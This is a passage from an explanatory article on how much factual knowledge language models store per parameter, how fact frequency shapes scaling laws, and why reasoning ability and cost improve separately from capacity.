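For model size, they ask how best to divide C bits among the facts. Each extra bit should go wherever it shortens the expected code most, which favours common facts, and facts below some frequency get nothing. If every stored fact takes about the same number of bits, the number of facts stored is proportional to C. The avoidable loss then comes mainly from the rest:

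Σ k^(−1/α) over all k > C, which is proportional to C^(1−1/α)

When α is one half, doubling the capacity halves the loss. This is a scaling law, a formula for how a model's loss falls as the model grows. Here it follows entirely from how often each fact occurs.

Pan and colleagues tested these predictions on invented biographies like the ones Allen-Zhu and Li used, but made some people appear much more often than others. Small models learned only the most common people, and larger ones gradually added rarer people. Each model had a frequency below which its accuracy collapsed, even after ample training. The loss fell faster when the frequencies were more uneven, as the theory predicts.

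When everyone appeared equally often in the data, the power law disappeared. The loss stayed almost flat as models grew, then dropped sharply and levelled off. A fixed number of bits per parameter would produce much the same shape. Suppose the facts total 100 million bits and models store 2 bits per parameter. A model with 1 million parameters misses 98% of the information, one with 10 million misses 80%, and one with 50 million misses nothing. Plotted against the logarithm of size, the loss stays nearly flat for a long stretch and then falls steeply. Smooth scaling laws are therefore compatible with a constant 2 bits per parameter, and whether the curve is smooth or abrupt depends on how often each person appears in the data.

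These tests support the account of how models learn facts, but they don't show that ordinary text follows the same assumptions or that the scaling of large models comes mainly from facts. The theory predicts where a model will lack knowledge, but not whether it will then give a wrong answer or decline to answer. On the three hardest levels of Li's test, when GPT-4.1 failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 98% to 99% of the time. Claude models did so about 11% of the time on average and otherwise declined to answer.

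### Facts and reasoning part ways

If stored bits determined ability, two models of the same size would score about the same on any test, regardless of when they were released. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* checks this by comparing open models on five benchmarks. The last column shows how much newer models gained over older ones of the same size.

| Benchmark | Questions | Models | R² with size | Points gained per month at a given size |
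|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* | Obscure facts | 93 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| MMLU | School and university exams | 30 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 25 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science | 30 | 0.52 | 1.99 |

Models of the same size improved by about 24 points a year on GPQA Diamond but hardly at all on the two tests of plain facts. Developers published the scores themselves, except those on Li's own test, and some of the gains could come from exam questions leaking into training data. The SimpleQA data cover only ten models. Still, the pattern is clear, and the gain is largest on the test that requires the most reasoning.

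Li presents the result as a refutation of the "densing law", the claim that the model size needed for a given level of ability halves about every 3.5 months. That rate would mean a gain of 1.3 points a month on Li's questions, but the 100 open models with known release dates gained 0.13 a month, which could be chance. Sturb and LawrenceC tried hard to overturn this finding, for example by comparing models only within the same family, but it held every time. They object only to the word "refutation", because nobody proposed the densing law for recall of facts.

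Letting a model reason at length before answering has a similarly uneven effect. Across 30 models that Li tested both ways, reasoning added 2.3 points on average. It helped most with moderately obscure facts and not at all with the most obscure. This makes sense if reasoning helps a model recall facts it has stored but can't supply ones it never learned. Reasoning has had a much larger effect on broader tests. Epoch AI reports that the top score on its general capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

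Falling prices also suggest that ability does not depend on a fixed stock of bits. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. Early in 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 750-fold drop. The underlying report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower fall, of 5 to 10 times a year.

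Prices are only indirect evidence of a model's size. Cheaper chips, lower precision and shorter answers reduce the cost without removing knowledge, and a mixture-of-experts model can store a lot of knowledge while using a small share of its parameters for each token. The comparison between models of equal size is better evidence that models can gain ability without gaining capacity.

### Keeping the facts somewhere else

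A model doesn't need to store a fact that it can look up. Cull and McCarthy compared storing facts with looking them up, using their small fictional worlds of 596 facts. One version of the model learned the facts through an adapter, while the other left its parameters unchanged and wrote a page of notes to consult when answering.

The notes took up at most 16 kibibytes (a kibibyte is 1,024 bytes), while even the smallest adapter took up about 175 kibibytes. That adapter has about 90,000 parameters, which at 2 bits each would hold about 22 kibibytes of facts, close to the size of the largest notes. Most of the notes' apparent advantage therefore comes from the gap between the size of a model's file and how much knowledge the file can hold.

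Unlike the adapter, the notes gained almost nothing when the facts followed patterns. When a whole region shared a hazard, the model mostly listed it again for every room. A person would probably have written the rule once, so this may reflect how the model wrote its notes more than any limit of notes themselves.

Factual answers don't indicate a model's size if the model can look things up. A small model with a search engine can correctly give the founding year of an obscure museum when a trillion-parameter model without one gets it wrong. Li's method therefore works only if the model answers from memory, and outsiders who query a commercial system can't always be sure that it does.

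### From bits to forecasts

Knowledge capacity can be used to estimate how large a model must be to hold a particular body of facts without looking them up. Dividing the total number of bits in the facts by 2 gives the minimum number of parameters needed. The model would need more parameters if the facts appear only rarely in training, and still more for language and other skills.

Capacity also roughly predicts how much a model can recall unaided. A model with ten times as many parameters should score about 16 points higher on questions like Li's, if its developer uses similar data and doesn't train it to refuse more often. For a single fact, how often the training text states it is a better predictor than capacity.

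The same arithmetic can't predict how well a model reasons. Two models with 33 billion parameters, released a year apart, would probably recall about the same number of obscure facts, but the trend in Li's data implies a 24-point gap between them on GPQA Diamond. Size still accounts for about half of the variation in scores on that test, perhaps because science questions require some scientific knowledge and because developers often give their larger models better training.

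Long tasks depend even less directly on stored facts. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, with no chance to correct mistakes, completes a 100-step task correctly 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. Training the model to check its work might achieve that improvement without teaching it any new facts.
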